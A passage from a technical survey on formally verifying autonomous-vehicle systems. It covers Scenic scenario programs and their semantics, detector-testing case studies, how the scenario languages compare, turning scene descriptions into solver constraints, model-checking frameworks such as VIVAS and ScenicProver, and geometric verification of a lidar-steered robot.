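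The phrases after `new Car` are specifiers. Each one sets some of the object's properties and may depend on other properties. `ahead of ego by gap` sets the position using the car's length, which by default depends on the car model. `facing … relative to roadDirection` depends on the position because the road's direction may vary from place to place. Scenic builds a graph of these dependencies and uses it to decide the order of evaluation, so the programmer can write the specifiers in any order. It reports an error if the dependencies are circular.

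The behaviour runs in steps alongside the simulator, and at each step Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`. While the tested car is closer than `trigger`, the second car brakes. When the condition becomes false, the second car resumes following its lane from where it left off. Scenic picks the value of `trigger` once per run, but a random choice inside a behaviour's loop would be repeated on every pass. A braking strength that changes at random in each of the benchmark's 238 steps could add as many as 238 parameters to the scene, which is harmless in a test but would greatly increase the computation needed for a proof.

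The first `require` is a hard constraint. At full braking (7.93 m/s²), the car needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v, so this line excludes starts where it cannot stop in time. The second `require` is a soft constraint that the gap be under 20 m in at least half of the scenes.

Scenic automatically requires that objects not overlap and that they lie inside the workspace. Up to version 2 it also required them to be visible from `ego`, but version 3.0 dropped that default, according to Scenic's release notes. The same text can therefore describe a larger set of scenes after an upgrade, and a proof about the old set would not cover the new one.

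### The program as a set of scenes

Scenic has a formal semantics, a set of rules that say exactly what each statement does. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which took Scenic scenarios to a test track, notes that these rules allow a program to serve as a precisely defined model of a system's environment. In the rules, σ holds the values of the variables, π the global parameters such as `weather`, and O the objects created so far. Two rules carry most of the meaning. The first covers random choices:

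⟨Range(a, b), σ, π, O⟩ → v with density 1/(b − a), for any v between a and b.

The second covers hard constraints:

if B is true in the state (σ, π, O), then ⟨require B, σ, π, O⟩ → ⟨pass, σ, π, O⟩.

No rule covers the case where B is false, so such a run gets stuck and Scenic discards it. The densities of the remaining runs are then scaled up to total 1. Each finished run produces the pair (π, O), which is one scene s, and the whole program defines a probability distribution over scenes.

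For the braking car, every pair of speed and gap starts with density 1/(30 × 60) = 1/1,800. The stopping condition removes the pairs below the curve gap = v²/15.86. This leaves about 1,233 of the 1,800 units of area, so each remaining pair has density of about 1/1,233. The map and the overlap check then remove some more pairs. The pairs that are left, together with the permitted angles, triggers, positions and weather, make up S. Proving that the system never fails requires only S, not the densities.

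Soft constraints are less straightforward. The rules treat `require[0.5] B` as a coin toss: with probability 0.5 it acts as a hard constraint, and otherwise it does nothing. Fremont and colleagues write that B then holds with probability at least 0.5. A calculation on this program shows that the rules as written don't guarantee it. Among the pairs that pass the stopping condition, 19% have a gap under 20 m. Discarding the runs in which the coin enforces the constraint and the gap is too long leaves a share of

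0.19 / (0.19 + 0.5 × 0.81) ≈ 32%.

The promise does hold if the sampler tosses the coin once and then redraws the scene until it passes. About 60% of scenes then satisfy the constraint (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19). Either way, the soft constraint removes nothing from S, since any scene can still occur when the coin toss doesn't impose the constraint. But a claim such as "the system fails in 1% of scenes" means something different under each reading.

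Scenic's `mutate` statement raises a similar issue. It adds random noise to the position and heading of objects, which is convenient for producing variants of a recorded scene. But the noise follows a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so S grows to include every position that the constraints allow. `TruncatedNormal`, which cuts the distribution off at given limits, is a better choice for a proof.

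A Scenic program defines the starting scene and a policy, a function that chooses the other agents' actions from the history so far, but it does not define what those actions do. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that the physics is an unknown black-box function to the program, and they leave the details of rendering to the simulator too. So Scenic supplies S and some of the behaviour in the loop, but F and g have to come from elsewhere.

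The parts of a scene that Scenic does define are in a form that suits analysis. Outside behaviours, a program may not branch on a random value, so every sample has the same list of objects. Scenic's sampler already uses this structure. If a car's centre is always at least 0.9 m from the edge of its outline, the sampler can shrink the road by 0.9 m on each side before picking a position, because a centre outside the smaller region would put part of the car off the road. This kind of pruning relies on small proofs about S, and in some scenarios it cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of three or more. Later work translates whole programs into constraints for a solver.

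### Finding out why a car detector fails

The main case study by Fremont and colleagues shows that a scene description is useful even without a proof. They tested SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars, on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The source code is closed, so they wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to place cars and set the camera, time and weather. Their programs could use any of 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather.

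The researchers trained the network on 4,000 images, 1,000 each from scenarios with one, two, three and four cars. They then compared it on general scenes and on two special cases:

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny, noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy, midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars it finds. On rainy nights the network found about as many cars as usual but reported more that weren't there. The two special cases differ in both time and weather, so comparing them can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness, though adding two more programs would have made this possible.

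A second experiment concerned cars that partly hide other cars. The baseline training set was 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's software drive. Replacing 250 of them with Scenic images of overlapping cars raised precision on scenes with overlap from 62.8% to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and barely changed it on ordinary scenes (72.9% and 73.1%). Results varied widely between runs, by about 6 points either way for the baseline.

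The third experiment is the best argument for writing scenes as programs. The network had labelled a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, as three cars. The researchers reproduced that scene as a program and varied one or two features at a time, with 150 images per variant. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, but moving the whole scene to a different background left it at 50.5%. Further variants suggested that the problem was cars close to the camera. When the researchers replaced 10% of the original training images with scenes of close cars, precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. The usual remedy of cropping, flipping and blurring the one failed picture lowered precision to 78.7%.

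All of this needed only the second level of access from the first section, in which the parameters and their ranges are visible. It didn't require knowing how the game turns "rain" into pixels, so the results can't establish anything for certain about the scenes between the sampled ones.

### Hidden objects and requirements over time

Early versions of Scenic worked in two dimensions and treated every object as a rectangle, so a robot vacuum cleaner under a table counted as a collision and a car behind a building counted as visible. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rectangles with three-dimensional meshes. To decide whether one object can see another, Scenic now sends rays from the viewer towards the object and checks whether anything blocks them.

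This matters for perception requirements. The pedestrian requirement in the previous section had to exclude people the camera cannot see, and a description can now identify them. This is approximate, because the check uses a limited number of rays and a narrow gap can fall between two of them. The check also covers only geometry, so Scenic treats a pedestrian in thick fog as visible, even though the pedestrian may not appear in the image at all.

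Version 3 also accepts constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of the case studies generates training images of a crossing car that stays hidden until it is close:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

In Scenic 2, a comparable condition on the order in which three cars enter an intersection required an eight-line monitor, a program that runs alongside the simulation.

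A `require` line states an assumption about the scenes, and Scenic discards every run that violates it. If an engineer wrote `require always (distance to other) > 5` to check that the tested car keeps its distance, Scenic would discard exactly the runs in which the car fails, and the remaining runs would all look safe. The engineer therefore has to state the property to be checked, Φ, separately. In the other case study in the Scenic 3 paper, a robot vacuum cleaner had to cover a third of a room within five minutes. The researchers wrote that condition as a formula outside the scene program and measured each of 25 runs per room type against it. With 16 toys on the floor, 44% of the runs failed.

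### Nineteen rules for one car

Real driving has many conflicting requirements. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a driverless Waymo car that swerved almost into the opposite lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. The benchmark combines Scenic programs with 19 formal rules covering collisions, clearances, speed limits, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Each rule has a score for how badly a run breaks it.

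A rulebook states which rules take priority. The benchmark gives each rule the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and adds the weights of the broken rules to get the error. If four rules have three, two, zero and zero rules below them, their weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking the first, which forbids collisions, and one of the last two gives an error of 9. Breaking all three lower rules gives only 6, so no combination of minor faults can add up to a larger error than a collision. Since 19 rules can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, Chang and colleagues sort them into groups and rank the groups.

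The rulebook's ranking matched human judgements about which of two drives was better in 80.9% of cases, close to the 84% rate at which a typical annotator agrees with the majority. Small changes in wording affected the ranking. For example, when the rule about the correct side of the road applied only to the car's centre instead of its whole outline, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed.

For ordinary traffic, a generator enumerates combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and an algorithm picks 200 scene programs so that every other combination differs from at least one chosen program in at most two features. Another 27 programs reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports filed in California. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted these from one-paragraph summaries, and people made mostly minor corrections. Two driving agents, one rule-based and one trained, broke at least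 one of 19 rules in 77% to 99% of the simulated runs, depending on the agent and the group of scenes. The rules include lane centring and smooth acceleration, so a violation is not necessarily a crash.

ScenicRules gives a verifier a good S and a detailed Φ, but all 19 rules concern positions, speeds and accelerations. None refers to camera images, so the benchmark tests perception only through its effect on driving.

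### How the other languages compare

Industry mostly uses other formats. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, publishes three of them. OpenDRIVE describes roads. OpenSCENARIO XML describes what happens on them as a storyboard of events, each with a trigger. OpenSCENARIO DSL serves the same purpose but is a programming language with general constraints. It was developed from M-SDL, a commercial language.

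The *Scenario Description Language (SDL)* from WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, has one level of near-English sentences for regulators and the public, and a stricter level with numerical ranges for test engineers. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) built *Paracosm* on top of a game engine. It treats every part of a scene as an object that receives and emits streams of values.

| | Scenic | Paracosm | WMG language | OpenSCENARIO XML | OpenSCENARIO DSL |
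|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and ranges | Yes | Intervals and lists | Ranges at level 2 | Typed parameters, ranges in a separate file | Typed, with units and ranges |
| Spatial relations | Many, freely combined | Relative placement, joined roads | Relative position and heading | Relative to lanes and objects | Relative to lanes and objects |
| Hard constraints | General | Ranges, no overlaps | Ranges, conditions on phases | Limits on single parameters | General |
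| Probabilities | Yes | No | Ranges without weights | Per parameter, in a separate file | Left to the tool |
| Behaviour and reactions | Behaviours, interrupts | Reactive objects | Triggered phases | Triggered events | Combined actions |
| Sensors and optics | Set outside the program | Sensor streams from the engine | No | No optics | No optics |
| Appearance | Passes values on | Light, fog, textured models | Rain, cloud, sun position | Rain, fog, sun position | Rain, fog, sun position |
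| Requirement | In a separate tool, VerifAI | Monitors | End conditions | Stop conditions | Coverage, recorded measures |
| Link to the image | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |

OpenDRIVE has no column because it covers only the static part: the course of each road, its lanes, junctions and signs. For that part it is the most useful format for a verifier, since it gives the course of a road as lines, arcs, spirals and polynomials rather than as a drawing. Scenic can read it and Paracosm can write it. The format records the position and colour of a lane marking, but not its wear or how it shines when wet.

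Paracosm comes closest to describing the picture. Its example program lets the light intensity range from 0.2 to 1.0 and the number of lanes be two, four or six. It also includes the requirements alongside the scene, as monitors. One monitor checks that the car hits nothing, and another checks that it has driven some minimum distance, because a car that never moves would pass the first.

Majumdar and colleagues also define measures of how well a set of tests covers the parameters. For on/off parameters, they require every combination of values of any k parameters to occur in some test. With 20 such parameters and k = 3, their formula gives about 110 random tests for a 99% chance of full coverage, while trying every combination of all 20 would take about a million. For continuous parameters, they measure the volume of the largest box that contains no test. A small volume doesn't give the guarantee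 a proof needs, because a box can be very thin and still stretch across the whole range of one parameter, so a scene inside it may be far from any test. They note that their results also hold for balls, which are more useful because a ball with a small volume (in a fixed number of dimensions) also has a small radius. A limit on the rate of change can then extend the test results to the scenes in between.

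### From parameters to pixels

The bottom row of the table is the same for every language. Fremont and colleagues run one Scenic program in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, to show that it is portable. The set of scenes is the same in both, but each simulator has its own g and produces its own images. A proof about a perception network in one simulator would therefore not apply to the other.

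The camera is a simple example of a missing parameter. Shenoy, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving*, connected Scenic to CARLA and set the camera's position, resolution and field of view in a configuration outside the Scenic program. Their camera took images 1,280 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 90°. At that setting, an obstacle 1.5 m wide at 20 m covers

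1.5/20 × 640/tan 45° = 48 pixels.

If someone changes the field of view to 60°, the same obstacle covers 83 pixels, and an obstacle that covers 48 pixels is almost 35 m away. The scene program stays the same, so a verifier that reads only that program would miss the field of view, the number that matters most for estimating distance.

CARLA lets a user set the cloud cover, rain, puddles, road wetness, wind, fog, and the sun's height and direction. The camera has settings for resolution, field of view, lens distortion and exposure. Most surface materials are fixed by the map and the vehicle models. The sun's angles have a geometric meaning, but rain and wetness run on a scale from 0 to 100 with no physical unit. The WMG language can specify 3 to 5 mm of rain per hour, so someone has to decide which CARLA values correspond to that. This is the same embedding gap that CAISAR closes for a network's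 inputs, but here it lies between the scene description and the renderer's settings.

Even so, CARLA's parameters are numbers with ranges, which a verifier can divide into cells. Grand Theft Auto V offered 14 weather names. A verifier can check them one by one, but there is no scene halfway between "clear" and "snow" to reason about, and the names don't specify what changes in the picture.

### Scenes given as text or as a layout

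The newest driving simulators are neural networks trained on recorded drives, and they generate camera video directly, without a conventional renderer. GAIA-2, which Wayve presented in 2025, takes as input the car's own motion, boxes for other road users, the camera geometry, the weather, the time of day and road features such as the number of lanes. Waymo's 2026 world model takes driving actions, a scene layout and written instructions. Both produce far more varied images than a game engine and expose some of the parameters that Scenic leaves out, but their inputs determine much less of the image than a game engine's do.

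The WMG language can describe the same conditions at two levels, which shows what gets lost in text. The level 1 version of one example mentions a light, cloudy sky with mist, rain and a moderate breeze. The level 2 version puts the sun 30 to 35° above the horizon, to the front right of the tested car, with five to six eighths of the sky covered. Glare, shadows and reflections depend on those numbers. A person or program working from the sentence alone has to invent them, and two readers will invent different ones. Similarly, if the collision report behind a near-accident program in ScenicRules doesn't record the gap between two cars, the language model or its human editor has to choose one. But the result is a program, so anyone can see and change the chosen range.

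A layout records objects' positions but not their appearance. A box 20 m ahead might contain a white van or a dark hatchback, and the generating network uses random numbers to determine which appears. The image is therefore g(s, z) rather than g(s), where z stands for everything the layout leaves open, and the requirement has to hold for all s and all z. In a generated video, z can have thousands of components with no individual meaning, so an engineer can't restrict them to "ordinary cars" as they could restrict a distance to a range.

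A generating network also makes the ground truth for the image uncertain. With a conventional renderer, a pedestrian is in the image because s contains one. A generating network may omit a pedestrian that is in the layout or add one that isn't. Φ would then test the perception network against a layout that doesn't match the image, and checking the layout against the image would again require a perfect pedestrian detector.

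## Turn the scene description into constraints a solver can use

Scenic samples scenes one at a time, but a proof needs the whole set S as constraints that a solver can combine with the network and the controller. The conversion takes six steps, most of which add scenes to S or remove some. Adding scenes over-approximates S, so the proof stays sound and the only drawback is false alarms. The proof doesn't cover any scenes that are removed, so the engineer has to state which ones are missing.

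### The two-car program as constraints

The example program in the previous section puts a tested car behind a second car, which pulls away from rest and brakes whenever the tested car comes within a trigger distance. The first step is to turn each `Range` into a variable with two limits. With v for the speed, h for the second car's angle and r for the trigger distance, this gives

0 ≤ v ≤ 30,  0 ≤ gap ≤ 60,  −5 ≤ h ≤ 5,  5 ≤ r ≤ 15.

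This step loses only the probabilities. The program also picks the tested car's position on the map at random. Fixing that position at one point on a straight road keeps the example small, but the proof then covers only that point.

The stopping condition is a hard constraint, v² < 15.86 · gap. Some SMT solvers can handle it directly, but a mixed-integer linear solver can't, because v² is not linear. Replacing v² with its tangent lines is sound, because v² ≥ 2av − a² for every number a, so every scene the program allows also satisfies 2av − a² < 15.86 · gap. With a = 0, 10, 20 and 30, these linear constraints allow gaps up to 1.6 m shorter than the program does. Scenic's automatic check for overlapping cars is also a hard constraint, but it involves sines and cosines of h, so it is easiest to leave it out. For ordinary cars, the check excludes only gaps below about 8 cm.

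The third step deals with probabilities. A proof that the system never fails can leave out the soft constraint on the gap and the 3-to-1 weights on the weather, but an unbounded distribution needs a cut-off. Suppose the program shifted the second car sideways by `Normal(0, 0.2)`, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Cutting the curve off at 0.6 m on either side omits 0.27% of the draws, so proving that the system never fails on the rest shows that it fails in at most about 0.27% of scenes. If the program drew a new shift at each of the benchmark's 238 steps, 47% of runs would contain at least one shift beyond the cut-off, so the same proof would show only that at most about 47% of runs fail.

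Each combination of discrete choices becomes a separate case. Two kinds of weather give two copies of the problem, and adding 13 possible models for the second car would give 26. Enumerating the cases introduces no approximation, but each added choice multiplies the work.

A solver also needs a fixed time horizon. The benchmark has 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, so the proof doesn't cover later failures. Each step gets its own copy of the distance and the two speeds, plus a yes/no variable for whether the tested car is within r. The lane-following behaviour is harder to convert because it is Python code, not a formula. A verifier can replace it with a range of accelerations, say 0 to 3 m/s², which is sound if the code never leaves that range. Starting from rest, the second car could then move anywhere from 0 to 6 m in two seconds, whereas the code would produce one position for each start.

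The last step covers the set with boxes for bound propagation. Dividing the full rectangle of speeds and gaps into cells of 1 m/s by 2 m gives 900 cells. The stopping condition excludes 258 of them, 584 lie entirely inside the allowed set, and 58 straddle its curved edge. The 642 cells that contain an allowed scene cover about 4% more area than the program allows. One of them has speeds from 29 to 30 m/s and gaps from 52 to 54 m. It includes a scene where the gap is 52 m but the car, at 30 m/s, needs 57 m to stop. If the second car stays still, as the acceleration range permits, the verifier reports a crash in a scene that the program excludes. Smaller cells reduce such false alarms but increase the number of boxes. Even at the current cell size, cutting the ranges of h and r into five pieces each gives 16,050 boxes for each kind of weather.

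### Discarding impossible placements

Scenic's sampler already does some of this by proving that certain regions can't contain a valid scene. Fremont and colleagues shrink the road so that a whole car fits on it, and they also prune by size and orientation. If a program describes several columns of queuing traffic, the sampler computes a minimum width for the arrangement and discards roads that are too narrow. If two cars must be close together and face in different directions, it can discard every stretch of road that has no suitably angled road nearby.

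For scenes that develop over time, Fremont and colleagues added pruning by reachability, which removes starting positions that force a violation later. For example, a pedestrian who walks at most 2 m/s and must reach a crossing within 11.9 seconds can't start more than 23.8 m away. If the pedestrian must also stay on the pavement, the sampler can measure that distance along the pavement, which excludes more starting positions. In some scenarios pruning cuts the number of samples to a third or less. It would also help a verifier, which wouldn't have to cover the discarded regions with boxes.

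After pruning, Scenic still relies on trial and error to find valid scenes. This fails in three dimensions because a few geometric constraints can reduce the valid region to a tiny fraction of the space. *ProbRobScene* (2020), a language for robot-arm scenes, therefore computes the valid regions in advance as convex polyhedra. A convex polyhedron is a list of linear inequalities, so a mixed-integer solver can accept these regions directly.

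If the constraints contradict each other, S is empty and "for all s in S" holds trivially, so a verifier will report any property as proved. A sampler would at least fail to produce a scene. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (2023) proposes a scene language that detects contradictions before sampling starts.

### Matching photographs to a program

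Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) automated much of the conversion in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, for the narrower question of whether a labelled photograph fits a given Scenic program. A developer who finds a failure in simulation can then collect matching photographs and run the network on them. The programs describe a single moment and include no behaviours.

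The translation turns `Range(2, 5)` into a new variable between 2 and 5, and a list of options into an "or" of equalities. `Normal` becomes the formula "true", which allows any value. Roads and junctions become sets of triangles, and a position has to lie in one of them. Placing one car ahead of another requires a rotation, which introduces sines and cosines. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so the method uses dReal, a solver that either proves that no solution exists or returns values that satisfy the formula approximately. That would suit a safety proof, because "no solution" means that no scene breaks the requirement, and the approximation can only cause false alarms.

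A single formula for the whole program was too hard to solve beyond toy examples, so the algorithm checks one feature at a time, in order of dependency. It first checks that the tested car's labelled position lies on a road. Then it substitutes that position into the remaining formulas and checks the car's heading before moving to the next car. If two cars depend on a point that the label doesn't record, such as a random spot on the kerb, it checks them together. It also tries every way of matching the objects in the photograph to those in the program.

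The test used 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Three people searched the same images by hand, and an image counted as a human match only if all three had chosen it.

| Scenario | Human matches | Algorithm's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, crossing or facing the car | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the car's path in a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
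| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Vehicle cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. Of its 20 extra matches, 12 were correct. The other eight came from wrong labels, such as a pedestrian on the pavement whose labelled position was in the junction. Searching all 700 images took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario. In a separate test, running time grew roughly linearly with the number of road users when the input specified which object was which, and exponentially when it didn't.

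These times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take. Most of the checks only put numbers into a formula, because a label fixes almost every variable. In a proof, the speeds, gaps and angles stay free, so the verifier can't check the features one by one and has to solve the single large formula instead.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) later extended the matching to recorded drives. It treats a behaviour as a function from everything an object has observed so far to the set of actions it might take next. This drops the probabilities of the actions, as the two-car conversion dropped the probabilities of positions.

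### Separate models of the traffic

Behaviours can contain arbitrary code, so several groups write a second, simpler model of the traffic in a language designed for proofs. They then analyse it with a reachability tool or a model checker, which examines all possible runs of a model.

*APEX* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) turns driving scenarios into reachability problems. It analyses the rules that choose a manoeuvre together with the planner that computes a smooth path. Earlier analyses divided the road into fixed cells and put a safety margin around every obstacle, which made many feasible plans look unsafe. *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) describes a successor with a library of five scenarios. The successor represents each vehicle as a hybrid automaton, which has a few modes (such as "drive", "pause" and "turn"), equations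 of motion for each mode, and conditions for switching between them. The reachability tool dReach then either proves the scenario safe or reports that a slightly perturbed version of it could fail.

In one scenario, the tested car turns right at a T-junction while another car approaches, with an acceleration that may take any value from 0 to 1 m/s². The first collision came from a modelling error, because nothing prevented the other car from accelerating into the back of the tested car. An added rule ends the scenario when this happens. Such a rule removes runs from the proof, and one that is too broad would also hide collisions that the tested car causes by pulling out too late. The next collision, which dReach found in 84 seconds, was a real fault in which the tested car failed to yield to an accelerating vehicle. With a stricter condition for starting the turn, dReach proved the scenario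 safe in 42 seconds. A version with more uncertainty about the other car's start and motion took nine minutes.

The proof is about the automaton, which differs from the car's software in one important part, the path planner. The planner solves an optimisation problem that a hybrid automaton can't contain, so a neural network trained to imitate the planner replaces it. Perception is a gap sensor that supplies the distance directly.

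*Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a fully discrete model of a car's control, written in LNT, a language for processes that exchange messages. The map is a graph, and each car or obstacle occupies a whole street at a time. With 22 streets and two obstacles that each make one random move, the model has 59,781 states, which the tools generate in about a minute. The authors checked that the car's recorded position always agrees with its moves. They also checked that every run ends with the car's arrival, a collision, or the obstacles completing their moves, a property that does not rule out collisions.

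Their perception model has a map of 10 by 10 cells and a laser scanner that covers 5 by 5 cells. The model marks hidden cells as unknown. They use the model to generate tests. An engineer specifies an ending, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and a tool extracts moves that lead to it. Another program turns those moves into a simulator scenario.

### VIVAS and the driving simulator

VIVAS, a framework from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, connects a model checker to a simulator and compares the two. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) models three cars on a three-lane road in one-second steps. The tested car stays in the middle lane and cruises at 5 m/s. The other two accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but they are not allowed to hit anything.

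An abstract scenario consists of two arrangements on a 3 by 3 grid around the tested car. In one example, a car starts ahead on the left and another alongside on the right, and later both are directly ahead. VIVAS has the model checker nuXmv try to prove that this sequence never happens, and the counterexample is a run in which it does. The grid allows 4,096 scenarios. The authors selected 144, and nuXmv found a run for every one. VIVAS then ran each in CARLA in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, which made 1,728 runs for each of four driving agents, all based on machine learning.

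| Driving agent | Runs that matched their abstract scenario | Scenarios matched at least once (of 144) | Runs with a crash into a car ahead | Matching runs with such a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 816 | 90 | 253 | 81 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 610 | 86 | 228 | 85 |
| TCP | 235 | 64 | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 231 | 35 | 222 | 18 |

The method proves only that the chosen arrangements are possible in the abstract model. The crashes are test results, and a low crash count can be misleading. TCP had the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane, and it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs.

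### When the model and the simulator disagree

Even Interfuser matched only 90 of the 144 scenarios, mostly because the model and CARLA move cars differently. The model limits braking to 4.6 m/s² and acceleration to 5.6 m/s², while cars in CARLA braked at up to 15 m/s² and accelerated at up to 12 m/s². A car at 12 m/s, the model's top speed, needs 15.7 m to stop in the model but only 4.8 m in CARLA. This mismatch wastes runs in test generation. It would also invalidate a safety proof, because a following distance that is safe behind a car in the model could be far too short behind one in CARLA.

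A proof about the model carries over to the simulator only if the model allows everything the simulator can do. In symbols, for every scene s and command u, F(s, u) must be among the next scenes the model permits. Wider limits on braking and acceleration would help but cause more false alarms. Showing that the condition holds for a driving agent built from large networks is far harder, and Goyal and colleagues designed VIVAS so that the condition doesn't need to hold.

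A monitor translates each CARLA run back into grid positions and checks whether the run followed its abstract scenario and whether the tested car met the requirement. Any crash is a failure, but a crash in a run that didn't follow the scenario also suggests that the model is too crude. Because cars are points in the model and boxes in CARLA, the monitor extends each grid cell by 3 m at both ends.

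The published constants also imply that the model's tested car never reacts to traffic, whereas the agents in CARLA do. At 5 m/s, the tested car brakes when a car in its lane is less than about 5.4 m ahead, but a separate constraint keeps cars in the same lane at least 7 m apart, so the braking rule never applies. The CARLA agents' speed also fluctuates by about 1 m/s, which is sometimes enough to leave the other cars in the wrong cells.

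The other two projects make weaker checks. O'Kelly and colleagues can replay a counterexample as video in a game engine, where a person may notice a car behaving absurdly. This can reveal that the model allows unrealistic behavior, but not that it leaves out realistic behavior, because missing behavior produces no counterexample to replay. Marsso and colleagues adapted their perception model to the simulator by adding a scheduler that makes every road user move once per time step. Without it, road users would move one after another and the simulated motion would be jerky.

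### Contracts for parts of the system

The most recent extension of Scenic, *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), avoids a second traffic model by keeping the scene program and the simulator. It splits the tested system into components and proves only what is practical to prove. Each component has a contract (A, G), which states that if the assumption A holds during a run, the guarantee G holds too. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations or a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The user can also assume that a contract holds with a stated probability, for instance based on a manufacturer's specification. Lean proofs about a component's code work only for a fragment of Scenic without loops.

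Their main example is an emergency brake that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate for vehicles above a certain width, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong, because the median of three numbers is always within the range of any two of them. Scenes that meet these conditions need no simulation of the perception system.

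In the two-car program, a proof covering clear weather would reduce the number of simulations needed, because the weather weights make three quarters of the scenes clear. If n randomly drawn scenes all pass, the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) with 99% confidence, or 0.46% for 1,000 simulations. With the proof, a clear scene counts as a pass without a simulation, so about 1,000 simulations are enough for 4,000 scenes, and the limit falls to 0.12%.

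Joining components weakens the guarantee. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, and the confidence levels multiply. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as specified with 99% probability and 99.9% confidence. Adding a perception contract with 98% probability and 99% confidence would give 97% probability at 98.9% confidence. In their two case studies, one on the brake and one on a drone, combining proofs and tests gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system for the same computing time.

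Writing the proofs for the brake by hand took significant time, while the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the AI can't create a false guarantee. The guarantees apply only to the simulated system, and the simulation of the brake leaves out image formation. Its camera takes the true distance and adds a little random noise.

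## Encode the camera exactly where the geometry is simple

ScenicProver's braking example leaves out image formation, but a verifier can include it when the scene is simple enough. If the sensor faces a few flat shapes of known size, the renderer g can be written out in about a page of geometry, which a solver can use directly. Yasser Shoukry and several co-authors have developed this approach since 2018, first for a laser scanner, then for a camera on a landing aircraft, and most recently for cameras viewing signs and runway markings.

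### A laser scanner between straight walls

A lidar scanner sends out laser beams in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) considers a robot that moves across a flat floor among straight-edged obstacles, steered by a neural network that takes the scanner's measurements as input.

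Suppose one beam always points east, and a wall runs north–south at x = 10 m. From the position (a, b), the reading is 10 − a. If the wall slants along the line x + y = 10, the reading is 10 − a − b. Both formulas are weighted sums of a and b plus a constant, so a solver can use them without approximation. The difficulty comes at the end of a wall, where the reading can jump. If the north–south wall stops at y = 4 and the next one stands at x = 20, the reading increases by 10 m as the robot moves north past y = 4.

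The jump always happens on the same line, so the method cuts the floor along it. In general, it draws a line backwards from every corner along the direction of every beam until the line meets an obstacle. Within each resulting piece, a given beam hits the same wall wherever the robot stands, and Sun and colleagues prove that every reading is then a weighted sum of the robot's coordinates plus a constant. The proof requires a scanner with a fixed heading, as on a drone that moves without turning. If the scanner rotated, the formula would include the tangent of the beam's angle and would no longer be linear.

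With 12 corners, 8 beams produce 137 pieces and 298 beams produce 142,487, which the program computes in 87 seconds. For each pair of pieces, a solver looks for a position in the first from which the network steers the robot into the second within one time step. If there is none, that move is impossible. The method marks every piece that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then keeps marking pieces from which a possible move leads to an unsafe one until there are none left to mark. A robot that starts in any of the remaining pieces never collides. This guarantee has no time limit, whereas the braking benchmark's covers 238 steps. It doesn't conflict with the undecidability result in the first section, because the method may discard safe starts, and in a bad case all of them.

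Most of the computation goes into analyzing the network. A network with 32 ReLUs has about 4.3 billion on/off combinations, but only 11 of them can occur in the piece of floor that Sun and colleagues examined. Recording the impossible combinations in advance cut the transition check for a network of 102 units from over an hour to about 7 seconds. With 142,487 pieces, there are about 20 billion pairs to check, though grouping the pieces rules out many pairs at once. The paper proves that the method is sound, but the published experiments only time the separate stages and don't include a finished safe set for any particular robot, so they don't show that the method can handle a realistic scanner from start to finish.

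### The runway in image coordinates

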